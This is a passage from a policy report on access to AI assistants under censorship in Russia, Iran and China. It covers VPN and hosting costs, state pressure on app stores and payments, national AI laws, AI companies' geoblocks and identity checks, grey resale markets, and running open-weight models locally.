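Real costs could be much higher because a chatbot usually reprocesses the earlier part of a conversation before each answer. If someone asks all 20 questions in one conversation, the model processes about 315,000 tokens a day instead of 30,000. But providers often charge less for text the model has just processed, which offsets some of this, and most people would probably ask fewer than 20 questions a day.

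At $1 per million tokens, a free assistant for 25 million Iranians would cost $22.5 million a month and use up the fund's annual budget in less than two months. The operator would have to ration use. Seven cents a month would buy about 47 short questions, which is enough for someone checking a rumour or asking about an arrested relative, but not for a student who wants help with every essay.

A funder could instead pay for the VPN and let people use the free version of a commercial assistant. The funder's cost would stay at about 7 cents, and the AI company would pay for the computing from its other revenue. This is by far the cheapest way to give many people a capable assistant, but it gives them no privacy from the company and no way around a geoblock.

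Subscriptions could support a hosted assistant, but each would cover fewer people who can't pay than a VPN subscription could. A payment of $2.80 a month could cover the subscriber and 39 others on a VPN that costs 7 cents per user, but only the subscriber and two others on an assistant that costs 90 cents per user. Volunteers can't easily fill the gap, because few people have the sealed hardware at home that would keep them from reading users' questions.

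Funders have less to pay for when a model runs on the user's own device. The user supplies the hardware and electricity, and the developer pays for the download, however many questions the user then asks. Lantern's figures suggest that the download is cheap. On its busiest day in Iran in early 2023, Lantern carried 13,715 terabytes, or at least 1.6 gigabytes for each of its 8.5 million monthly users there. If that is right, downloading a 2-gigabyte model uses little more data than the average user's VPN traffic that day.

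Most of the remaining costs, such as testing the model in Persian, translating the app and checking its security, don't rise with the number of users. Grants suit this kind of work, and the Human Rights Foundation already makes some for AI. If the money stops, existing copies keep working but stop improving, whereas a hosted assistant goes offline when nobody pays for its servers. People whose phones can't run a useful model are left out, and buying them better phones might cost a funder far more than years of VPN service.

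## Laws and enforcement records: pressure on users, app stores and developers

Russian officials have repeatedly ruled out a full ban on VPNs. They have instead put pressure on nearly everyone a VPN user depends on, including app stores, phone companies, banks and online shops. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) connects this to the limits of Russia's filters, which are reportedly close to capacity. An order to an app store requires no filtering equipment, though it works only if the company obeys. The state still blocks VPNs, and ten services reported tighter restrictions in one week after the September 2026 elections, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026).

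### Penalties for users

In Russia, using a VPN can count against a suspect well before a court treats it as an aggravating circumstance. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported in October 2026 that investigators cite VPNs and self-deleting messages when they ask courts to jail suspects before trial. They describe both as methods of concealment that could obstruct the investigation. Experts point out that neither by itself is a lawful reason for detention.

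This account comes from a member of the president's human rights council and concerns people who are already suspects. Privacy features can evidently count against someone the police arrest for another reason, but the account isn't evidence that the police arrest people for having a VPN. An investigator might find an AI assistant that deletes each conversation just as suspicious as a messenger that does.

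Iran went further and made using "unauthorized" VPNs a crime in February 2024, according to Freedom House's *Another Door Closes*. Two years later, demand there still reached 25 million users. The law may have frightened some people, but clearly not most. The police can still use a law that millions of people break, because they can choose whom to charge.

### Advertising bans and app stores

Russia restricted the promotion of banned VPNs in early 2024 and banned VPN advertising in mid-2025. The Moscow Times reports maximum fines of 150,000 roubles ($1,846) for individuals and 500,000 roubles ($6,153) for companies. These fines are a more serious threat to a blogger in Moscow than to a VPN company registered abroad, because a Russian court can't easily collect from the company. The 2024 law also covers instructions for using a banned VPN, so it puts people who publish tutorials at greater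 risk than those who set up a VPN on a relative's phone.

The evidence of enforcement is much better for app stores. At the Russian authorities' demand, Apple removed 7 apps in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a worldwide total of 2,045 for that year, so Russia accounted for about 59 per cent. Apple doesn't say which apps it removed, but the investigative outlet iStories believes they were mainly VPNs. Google's figures offer some support for this. Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent Google 801 demands to remove circumvention services in 2025, though not every demand necessarily led to a removal.

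The removals continued in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) described intensifying blocking and app-store takedowns in September. Tsukayama's *Why VPNs Are Worth Defending* (2026) noted that developers were again reporting removals at the end of October.

One of the removed apps, Incy, is free and has no servers of its own, so users have to add the settings for a server they already have. Its developers learned on 27 October that Apple had taken it out of its Russian store. Roskomnadzor cited Article 15.1 of Russia's information law, which governs the blocking of resources that contain forbidden information, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026) ("Apple resumes VPN purge at Roskomnadzor's demand"). The removal matters for AI because an app that comes without a model and runs whichever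 one the user loads is similar, and its developer couldn't count on that design to keep it in the store.

Apple said disobeying could mean it "would no longer be able to operate an App Store" in Russia, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (July 2025), Apple similarly argued that it had to obey "lawful orders" to keep communications services available to Russians. Leaving would take away other useful apps, along with the remaining VPNs. But Apple could use the same argument to justify any number of removals, and the number of removed apps rose sevenfold in the year after Apple made it.

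People can still get an app in several ways after a store removes it. Apple removes an app only in the country that demanded the removal, so a person with a foreign account can still install it. After Apple removed Amnezia VPN, its makers released another app that accepted the same keys and subscriptions. Happ, a popular app similar to Incy, disappeared in June 2026 and came back within days. Android users had an easier option because they could still download VPNs from Google Play.

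Comparing removal counts between countries can also mislead. Apple removed 1,307 apps in China in 2024, but 1,131 of them were games without the required licence, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. In 2025 it removed only 196 there. China had ordered VPNs out of the store in 2017, so by 2025 there were probably few left to remove. Russia, where the number of removals was much larger, was still clearing them from the store.

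### Payments and the mobile surcharge

After Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in 2022, many iPhone owners paid for apps from their mobile phone balance. The authorities blocked these payments on 1 April 2026, and people in Moscow confirmed to The Moscow Times that the method no longer worked. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, expected little effect on VPN use, because Android payments still worked and high fees had already put many people off paying through Apple.

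Foreign sanctions also limit Russians' access to VPNs. An expert at Teplitsa, a project that connects non-profits with programmers, said payment difficulties and companies' refusal to serve Russians were significantly reducing the number of people who could pay for a foreign VPN. A developer who wants Russian users therefore has to find a way for them to pay, even if the Russian state does nothing more.

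The planned surcharge on foreign mobile traffic has received more attention but had less effect. In spring 2026 the digital ministry wanted operators to charge customers for each gigabyte of international data they used above 15 a month, reportedly at up to 150 roubles ($1.80) per gigabyte. Someone who used 25 gigabytes would have owed up to 1,500 roubles (about $18).

| When | State of the plan |
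|---|---|
| March 2026 | Charges above 15 gigabytes a month from 1 May |
| Before the May deadline | Moved to 1 June because of trouble with tracking and billing |
| 21 May | Postponed until after the September elections |
| 5 October | Charges above 50 gigabytes, on 5G only, with another delay possible |
| 28 October | The ministry discusses a cap on foreign traffic, size undecided |

The first three rows come from The Moscow Times' *Russia Postpones Planned Surcharges on Mobile VPN Traffic Until Later This Year* (2026). An industry source said in May that a working billing system would take three or four months to introduce. Vek's *Минцифры готовит плату за зарубежный трафик в 5G* (2026) ("Digital ministry prepares charge for foreign traffic on 5G") reports that operators still had no technical solution in October and that experts expected the 5G version to affect only a small share of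 users. Sergeeva's *Минцифры вновь обсуждает введение лимита на зарубежный интернет-трафик* (2026) ("Digital ministry again discusses limit on foreign internet traffic") reports that the digital ministry is also considering compulsory filtering of international traffic. Tom's Guide's *AdGuard's TrustTunnel iOS client pulled from Russian App Store* described the charges as already introduced, but these later reports contradict that.

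Even the original version would barely have affected a text assistant. Assuming 10 kilobytes per question and answer, 20 a day would use about 6 megabytes a month, and still less than 1 gigabyte if a tunnel added a hundred times as much padding. But a phone with its VPN always on may send all its traffic abroad, including visits to Russian sites. A surcharge would give people a reason to switch the VPN off between uses, and they would again need the extra step of switching it on before asking a foreign assistant.

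### Domestic websites that refuse VPN users

The digital ministry could put stronger pressure on Russian companies. It asked major platforms, including banks and online marketplaces, to refuse VPN users or risk losing their place on the allowlist of sites that stay open during shutdowns, according to The Moscow Times, citing the newspaper Kommersant. Meduza reports that major platforms had complied by mid-April. Losing that place could cut a bank or shop off from all its mobile customers for days at a time, so the platforms had good reason to accept the smaller, steadier loss from turning away VPN users.

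The Russian state has also tied public services to software it prefers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia digital iron curtain falls on internet freedom protection day* (2026), users reported that they couldn't open the portal Gosuslugi without installing the messenger Max. Experts said in March that Max might be checking phones for a VPN, which Max denied.

These refusals probably reach more ordinary users than any other state measure except blocking. They interrupt people who would never read the relevant laws, and they don't require court cases. But they mostly lead people to switch off their VPN for a few minutes or carry a second phone. VPN use fell in July 2026, reportedly because connections were unstable, so blocking may well have reduced use more than the administrative measures did. No study has separated the two effects.

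App store removals are more likely to matter now than in 2023 because someone who has lost one VPN to blocking may have trouble finding the next. CEPA writes that bans and pressure on app stores in 2023 simply moved Russians to tools the state hadn't blocked yet, and that informal networks between users began to take over. Apple's 12 removals that year suggest the pressure was still light.

### Pressure on developers

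A developer abroad risks losing customers. On 28 April 2026 Apple told AdGuard that its TrustTunnel app contained content illegal in Russia, then removed it from the Russian store. The TrustTunnel protocol is open source, so the removal didn't stop anyone from copying the code or building another app with it.

A developer inside the country risks much more. In August 2015 clowwindy, the Chinese programmer who created Shadowsocks, wrote that the police had told them to stop working on it and then to delete the code from GitHub. Clowwindy complied, but the tool survived because other programmers already had copies and kept working on it. China was still developing ways to detect Shadowsocks in 2019 and 2021.

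### Licensed VPNs and punishment in China

In China, State Council rules dating from 1996 require international internet traffic to pass through state gateways, and police can fine people who use another channel up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100). A ministry notice in January 2017 banned unapproved VPN businesses, but companies can lease approved cross-border lines for internal use.

Punishments vary widely. At the end of 2018, police in Guangdong fined a man 1,000 yuan for using Lantern. In 2023, police in Chengde confiscated 1.058 million yuan that a programmer had earned by working remotely for a foreign company, on the grounds that he had used an unapproved channel to do it. Sellers can face harsher penalties. In 2017, a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison and fined him 500,000 yuan for selling VPN access without a licence. These cases show that the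 threat is real, but not how likely punishment is. The more than 3,000 airport websites that Habib and colleagues found suggest that many sellers think the risk is worth taking.

Russian officials have suggested a similar system, in which the only permitted VPNs would be licensed by the FSB security service and wouldn't get past blocks. *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* (Eckel) describes a proposal for a government VPN that reportedly left industry insiders unimpressed. There is demand for approved tools, and Russian agencies reportedly spent at least $145 million on them in 2024, according to Freedom House. Licences would also separate business traffic from the rest, which would lower b in the blocking inequality.

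### Russia's law on large AI models

Russia's first comprehensive law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters that can serve as a basis for other software. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe it as a bargain. A developer can have its model recognised as "sovereign" or "national", which brings state support and possibly a protected market. In return, the developer must be a Russian company and must generate and store the model's answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

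The government hasn't yet decided how to test a model's values. Under the proposed scheme, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to bypass its safeguards, and the digital ministry would make the final decision. The ministry is reportedly drafting the rules with the FSB and the agency responsible for technical security.

The first draft, published in March, was much broader. It covered the rights of individuals, intellectual property and the duties of everyone from model developers to the companies that use their systems. Lawyers and businesses criticised it for poor drafting and for giving officials wide new powers, and by June the government had replaced it.

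The final version was also less restrictive for foreign models. Kodachigov (2026), in *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* ("Russia gives up ban on foreign neural networks"), reports for the newspaper Izvestia that the state would not require every Russian information system to use a Russian model. The government would decide which models sensitive sectors may use, and foreign systems already working there could stay until 2032 if their data remained in Russia. Other businesses could choose their own models. The dropped requirement covered what organisations install, so it would have affected a hospital or a bank more directly than a person using a chatbot at home.

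The final law could still reach foreign developers, because it covers large models available to users in Russia. It could also hurt them indirectly, because if public bodies and big companies move to approved Russian models, fewer businesses will complain when the state blocks a foreign assistant.

A ban on foreign open-weight models would be harder on Russia. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model family, and T-Bank and the phone company MTS also build on Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch but modelled its design on China's DeepSeek. Blocking the sites that host such weights would cut off the companies the state is trying to support, unless it gave them special access.

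### China's rules for public AI services

China regulates the service more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output such as incitement to subversion. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024.

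A technical standard from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and when testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a third set it should answer. This last rule stops a provider from passing by having its model refuse everything political.

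Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for more monitoring of AI risks. The Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's targets included both unregistered services and tools for making fake images of people, so the total doesn't show how many products broke the registration rule.

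### Private use of a foreign or local model

Neither Russia's nor China's AI rules make it an offence for a person to use a foreign model or run one at home. Russia's law sets conditions for developers. China's 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Under the measures, the authorities must act against a foreign service that breaks the rules, usually by blocking it.

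Other laws still apply to the user. Someone in China who reaches a foreign assistant through an unapproved VPN can be fined for the connection, and anyone who posts AI-generated text online there has to declare it. In Russia, deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist works has carried a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $37 to $62) since September 2025. A court might count a question typed to a chatbot as a search. The company's records could provide the evidence if the assistant is hosted, but the police would need the user's device if the model runs locally.

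### When people copy a model from one another

Passing a model from person to person avoids most of these points of pressure, though not all of them.

| Point of pressure | What it can do to a VPN | What it can do to a copied model |
|---|---|---|
| User | Add to the trouble of someone already under investigation | The same, and saved conversations may be on the device |
| Seller | Stop open advertising | Little, since the copy can be free |
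| App store | Remove the app | Remove the app that runs the model |
| Payment | Stop subscriptions | Nothing |
| Domestic websites | Refuse the connection | Nothing, as the model makes no connection |
| Developer | Cut off servers and updates | Delay new versions, or shape the model before release |

App stores matter most for iPhones. A friend can hand over the model on a memory card, but an iPhone needs an app to run it, and most people can get one only from Apple's store. On an Android phone or a laptop, the friend can pass on the app as well. Bundling the model with an app that people already want would also help iPhone users, although Apple could remove that app too.

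Russia's definition of a large model can include models small enough to copy this way. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a 2-gigabyte file can hold about 4 billion parameters, four times the legal threshold. The law doesn't punish the person holding the file, but a later amendment could use the same definition to prohibit distributing unapproved models. That would threaten people who publish download links much more than it would threaten two friends sharing a memory card.

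A state has the most influence over a copied model before anybody copies it. A Chinese developer that wants to offer its model to the public at home must get the service through the content tests, and it may train the required answers into the weights it publishes, and so into every copy. If a Russian company builds on such a model and seeks sovereign status, the model would also have to pass the Russian government's values test. The user could end up with a model that two governments helped to shape, even though nobody can block or monitor it.

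## Hosted AI services in restricted countries: company rules and resale markets

AI rules in Russia and China don't forbid people to use a foreign model at home, but most of the companies behind the leading American assistants refuse to serve people there. OpenAI and Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, each publish a list of the places they serve. China, Russia and Iran are missing from both OpenAI's list and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of the places it refuses to serve, so users have to notice that their country is missing from the list of places it does.

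Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini is unavailable to ordinary users in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Hong Kong. Surfshark sells VPNs, but it drew on Google's own list. It found no such list for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which is available wherever the social network X is. China, Russia and Iran all restrict X, so Grok users there may only have to get past the state's block.

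Anthropic's list tracks repression no better than OpenAI's. It leaves out Myanmar, which OpenAI serves, but includes Turkmenistan, where the government restricts X.

### Location, payment and passports

Companies can easily check a user's internet address, but users can change it with a VPN, so companies check other things too. OpenAI blocks people who use a payment method from outside its supported countries. In 2025 Anthropic required a phone number from a supported location to log in, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Location checks can also block people they aren't meant to block. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account at home may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported country, and may still see an error after returning.

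Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has also allowed it to ask consumers for proof of identity, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a passport or another government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for instance to review an appeal, but promises not to copy them or train models on them. It also promises to share identity data beyond its fraud-prevention partners only where the law requires it.

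A VPN doesn't help when an AI company asks a user for a passport. Even if the user passes the check, the company can then connect their legal name to their account. Someone asking about an arrested relative can no longer do so anonymously, although they may fear their own government much more than a company in California.

### Why the companies refuse

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the fullest explanation for such restrictions. Authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic worries that these companies could use Claude to build military or intelligence tools, or to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's answers). Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad, so Anthropic extended its ban to businesses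 controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those businesses operate. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect.

These arguments are about companies. The only reason in Anthropic's statement that applies to a private person in Moscow or Tehran is the general "legal, regulatory, and security risks" behind its list of regions. Distillation requires a large number of answers, so limiting each account's use would hinder it without shutting out someone who asks 20 questions a day.

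Propaganda is harder to limit this way, because a few accounts can write a lot of comments. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) ("Russia may have begun blocking ChatGPT") lists several groups of Russian accounts that OpenAI has removed. One belonged to Rybar, a project linked to the Russian military, and another promoted an invented research institute. OpenAI doesn't support Russia, but its geoblock hadn't kept these groups from using ChatGPT.

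Sanctions are a stronger reason in Iran, which is under a near-total US trade embargo. The embargo has had exceptions for communication tools. General License D-2, which the US Treasury issued in September 2022, allowed companies to offer Iranians internet communication services, such as social media, video conferencing and automated translation. ChatGPT launched two months later, so the drafters were probably not thinking of AI assistants. An assistant fits the license's examples fairly well when it translates messages but badly when it writes software, so a cautious company would probably want written confirmation before offering a general chatbot. Even a clear exemption would not require a company to serve Iranians. The United States has no comparable embargo on China, so sanctions alone can't explain why the companies refuse users there.

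The US government can also cut off users' access to a model in supported countries. In June 2026 it blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, within about a week of its release. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July. Techzine suspected that Anthropic had introduced identity checks partly so that it could restore access.

### Critics of the state lose access too

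When an AI company refuses to serve a whole country, it also cuts off the government's critics. This may well hurt the critics more than the government, which can pay for domestic models or pay people abroad to open accounts. A reporter who wants to check a leaked document has fewer alternatives.

Companies can't simply make an exception for dissidents, because an intelligence officer can claim to be one. Tor's developers have the same problem when they hand out bridges to strangers. An AI company could ask press-freedom groups to vouch for people, which would help known journalists more than unknown students. It could also refuse organisations but allow individuals a limited number of questions. Anthropic's stated reasons fit that policy better than a ban on everybody, except where sanctions law requires a ban.

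### ChatGPT's failures in September

It can be hard to tell whether a state or a company is blocking a service, as happened in Russia in autumn 2026. On 6 September, people in 27 regions began reporting that ChatGPT's website or app wouldn't open, or that they couldn't log in. Comss, a Russian technology site, tested the service from five connection points in the country. According to The Moscow Times, every connection to chatgpt.com failed during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange that sets up encryption, and no request reached OpenAI's servers. Other addresses, such as openai.com, still worked.

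This pattern fits a state filter that reads the site's name and cuts the connection. A company refusing a user would more often complete the handshake and then show an error message. But the tests are inconclusive, because a company can also drop connections early, and chatgpt.com might have had a technical fault. A better test would send the name chatgpt.com from Russia to an unrelated server that normally answers. If that connection broke too, OpenAI could not be the cause. The Moscow Times quoted neither the Russian regulator nor OpenAI, and it hedged its headline with "may".

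Users need to know the cause, because a VPN that gets them past the state's filter can also cost them the account.

### Claude's blocks in October and November

Anthropic wrote to the owners of the Claude accounts it closed, so there was no such doubt about who was responsible. Reports of closures began on 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) ("Claude users in Russia complain of blocked accounts"). The letters cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of the rules. One recipient was Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at Yandex. Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

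By late October, Russians abroad were complaining too. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, a country Anthropic supports, who lost his account as soon as he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. Many of the government's critics have left Russia, so these complaints are the closest evidence here for the objection that geoblocks hurt dissidents. However, none of these users described themselves as dissidents.

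Anthropic's published policy on regions doesn't mention citizenship. Meduza could not establish why Anthropic had asked these people for documents or banned them, and the company didn't comment. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page on identity checks listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban, so someone who had opened an account in Moscow and then emigrated might lose it on those grounds. This wouldn't explain every case. The complaints come from people who lost access, so they can't show how many Russians abroad passed the check.

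Russian media then reported an existing Anthropic ban as new. The ban, which dated from the previous year, covered companies under Russian control and Russian companies' employees abroad. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) ("Anthropic tightens Claude access rules for companies from Russia") reported that organisations under Russian control would lose access from 12 November. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found them identical. The change on 12 November was to Anthropic's usage policy, including its sections on election deception, weapons software and surveillance.

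Enforcement of the old rule may still have become stricter, which can feel the same as a new rule to users who lose their accounts. BFM.ru's *Российские пользователи Claude столкнулись с новой волной блокировок* (2026) ("Russian Claude users face new wave of blocks") reported many complaints just before the new policy took effect.

### How many Russian accounts were affected

CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) ("Up to 90% of accounts from Russia have lost access to Claude AI") reported that up to 90 per cent of accounts from Russia had lost access under Anthropic's new rules. This is the most widely repeated figure, and it comes from Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian AI company MWS AI, who gave it to the state news agency TASS. But Kopylov made a weaker claim. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) ("Claude closes its doors") quotes him as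 estimating that about nine in ten active accounts had faced some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block.

MWS AI also estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the people Anthropic asked for documents had passed the check. If that is right, the two versions may be close. Of 100 active accounts, 90 would have faced a restriction. If Anthropic had asked all 90 users for documents, no more than four or five would have passed, and about 85 would have lost access or been about to lose it.

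The method behind both numbers is a bigger problem. MWS AI combined information from people in the industry, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers, and Life.ru gives no sample size. People who lose an account tend to post about it, while those who still have one have good reason to keep quiet. MWS AI also competes with foreign developers for Russian customers, and Life.ru receives funding from Russia's digital ministry. The estimate is fair evidence that the blocks reached a large share of paying users, but it is too imprecise to show whether that share was 60 or 90 per cent.

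Some Russian businesses have been moving to Chinese models. On Kodik, a Russian AI platform, the share of requests going to Chinese models rose from 15.4 per cent in May to 38 per cent in November. The period starts well before the October blocks, and some Chinese models are cheaper, so Anthropic's refusals probably explain only part of the rise. Still, in this case an American company's rules are helping to move users to substitute platforms, which a censor would otherwise have to do.

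Such refusals also lower b in the blocking inequality, because once a company has cut off its business users in Russia, the state can block its assistant with little harm to the economy.

### The resale market

Many Russian companies use intermediaries to access foreign AI models. Most of the figures below come from GPTunneL, a Russian aggregator that sells access to many of these models, and first appeared in Vedomosti's *Серый доступ к зарубежным ИИ-моделям оценили в 100–150 млн рублей в месяц* ("Grey access to foreign AI models estimated at 100–150 million roubles a month", 2026). The comparison also draws on The Moscow Times and Vedomosti's *Рынок легального корпоративного доступа к ИИ-моделям достиг 3 млрд рублей* ("Market for legal corporate access to AI models reaches 3 billion roubles", 2026).

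| | Unofficial resellers | Legal intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly turnover | 100–150 million roubles (about $1.2–1.8 million) | 700 million roubles (about $8.6 million) |
| Growth | From almost no sellers in late 2025 to about 50 by August 2026 | Turnover up fourfold in eight months |
| Price | Sometimes 70 per cent below the official rate | The intermediary keeps up to 10–20 per cent of what a request costs |

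On these figures, unofficial resellers have between an eighth and a sixth of the market, and each takes in an average of 2 to 3 million roubles a month. "Legal" presumably means legal in Russia, because reselling access there breaks OpenAI's rules whether or not the seller pays Russian taxes.

The count of sellers also comes from GPTunneL, according to Lenta.ru, and covers individual entrepreneurs who sell to businesses, so it would miss people who sell accounts to private users on Telegram. GPTunneL competes with these sellers and gains if customers see them as risky, but that gives it no obvious reason to invent a particular turnover figure. The estimate is probably good enough to show that a market appeared within a year, but not to track its size from month to month.

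A few days later, Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) ("Buyers of grey access to Claude brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion") reported a much larger figure and described middlemen constantly looking to replace blocked accounts. Even at 150 million roubles a month, Russia's unofficial resellers would take in only about $22 million a year, roughly a hundredth of the $2.3 billion. The larger figure must therefore cover other countries or count something different, so it shouldn't be used to measure Russian demand.

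### What cheap access may cost the customer

The lowest prices suggest that some resellers make money in another way. A source at a cloud provider told Vedomosti that Chinese middlemen often charge 10 per cent of the real price, and that they profit by saving customers' questions and answers to train their own models. Roman Kutsev, founder of the model-comparison service LLM Arena, warned of the same risk, as The Moscow Times reports.

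This evidence is weak because the main source is anonymous and works in a business that may compete with the middlemen, and neither account includes a technical test. But the prices fit the claim. A seller who paid the full rate and charged a tenth of it would lose nine roubles for every rouble of sales. Such a seller must be getting access for much less, earning money from the data, or both, and customers can't tell which.

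If the report is right, geoblocks may also contribute to the copying that Anthropic wants to prevent. A Russian programmer who would have paid Anthropic directly instead sends questions through a Chinese middleman, who gets both the questions and Claude's answers. The middleman would probably have other customers anyway, so nobody can say how much the Russian trade adds to the copying.

A researcher could test resellers for misuse of submitted text without seeing their servers, for example by sending each one a document containing unique invented facts and a unique web address, then watching for visits to that address. A visit would show that somebody had kept or passed on the text, but a lack of visits would not rule this out.

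### How far the Russian case applies to China and Iran

The evidence from China is mostly about access rather than money. Bao and colleagues' study of scientists points to widespread use of ChatGPT despite the restrictions, and most of the airports that Habib and colleagues tested could reach both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's complaint about subsidiaries shows that companies had access too. Chinese middlemen sell access to Russians, so a resale trade evidently exists in China as well, though the Russian figures don't indicate its size.

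Chinese citizens have also faced identity checks on Claude, but according to Meduza some passed with a Chinese passport. Neither China nor Russia is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so this is further evidence that the company doesn't reject people for citizenship alone.

Such a business is harder to run in Iran. An Iranian reseller would have to pay a foreign supplier despite sanctions, and customers would have lost the service during the 2026 shutdown no matter how much they had paid. Iranians who want a foreign AI assistant probably depend more on free access, or on relatives and friends abroad, than Russian businesses do.

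### When the provider doesn't want the user

VPN providers want their blocked users back, but Anthropic has a reason to ban someone in Russia again if they get back into Claude after a ban, even though it loses a subscriber. The user therefore has to get past both the censor and the company, and the company knows far more about them. Disguising their traffic doesn't stop the company from seeing their account, their payment and every question they ask. Someone who asks in Russian about a Moscow electricity bill, for example, has probably revealed where they live.

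People are also less likely to recommend an assistant to friends if the company may shut them out at any time. A banned Claude user may lose a year of conversations and work, whereas someone whose VPN is blocked can install another in a minute. One of the users Meduza describes could still export his chats, but his appeal failed.

A reseller can give customers access to a restricted AI service, but if it passes their questions on through its own service, it receives them in plain text, unlike an airport (a paid proxy service). Private inference would protect customers from the reseller only if their own devices set up the encrypted session with the sealed hardware and checked the hardware's proof of identity. If the reseller's server does this instead, the check reassures only the reseller, who can still read everything before sending it on.

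A company that wants to protect people in restricted countries would therefore have to accept them as direct customers. Otherwise, a journalist might send leaked documents to a middleman in China who charges a tenth of the price and keeps a copy.

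## Open models and private AI services: tests and early projects

A journalist who runs an open-weight model on a laptop doesn't need a middleman or an account. No company can geoblock the model after the download, and no prompt has to leave the device. Free apps have made this fairly easy. The toolkit in the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* lists PocketPal and Atomic Chat for phones, and Ollama and LM Studio for computers. It also lists Locally AI for Apple devices, with a warning that outsiders can't inspect that app's code. Users can check whether a model runs locally by switching off the network connection and seeing if it still answers. But an untrustworthy app could still save the conversation and send it later.

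Privacy also depends on how the user reaches the model. Some people use Telegram to send instructions to an agent, a program that carries out tasks with a model's help. Telegram may be able to read those instructions even if the model runs on a computer at home.

### What fits on a phone or laptop

A model's parameters have to fit in the device's memory, and the space they need is easy to work out:

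memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. People who run them at home usually round the parameters to about 4 bits each, which slightly reduces accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 GB of memory, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB. The conversation uses some additional memory, and a phone also needs memory for its operating system and other apps.

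| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Where the model might run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | Many recent phones |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A high-end phone or an ordinary laptop |
| 80 billion | 40 GB | A computer with unusually large memory |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek's R1) | About 336 GB | A server |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several AI chips |

Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. This makes them faster but doesn't save much memory, because the next word may need different ones.

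García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tested two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 95 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and the 80-billion-parameter model solved 97 per cent. The gap was wider on questions that require specialist knowledge. The smaller model scored 67 per cent in engineering and 55 per cent in philosophy, while the larger scored 77 and 73 per cent. A copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits would probably score slightly lower. None of these tests was in Persian or Russian.

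Going by these results, a small model is better at reasoning than at recalling facts, so the journalist would do better to give it a document to translate or summarise than to ask it what happened in 1989.

The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) says that people could run a fully local chatbot on an iPhone by May 2026, and that the top open models rival the best closed ones. The best open models trail by only a few months, but they need hundreds of gigabytes, so someone with only a phone is much further behind.

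### How private inference works

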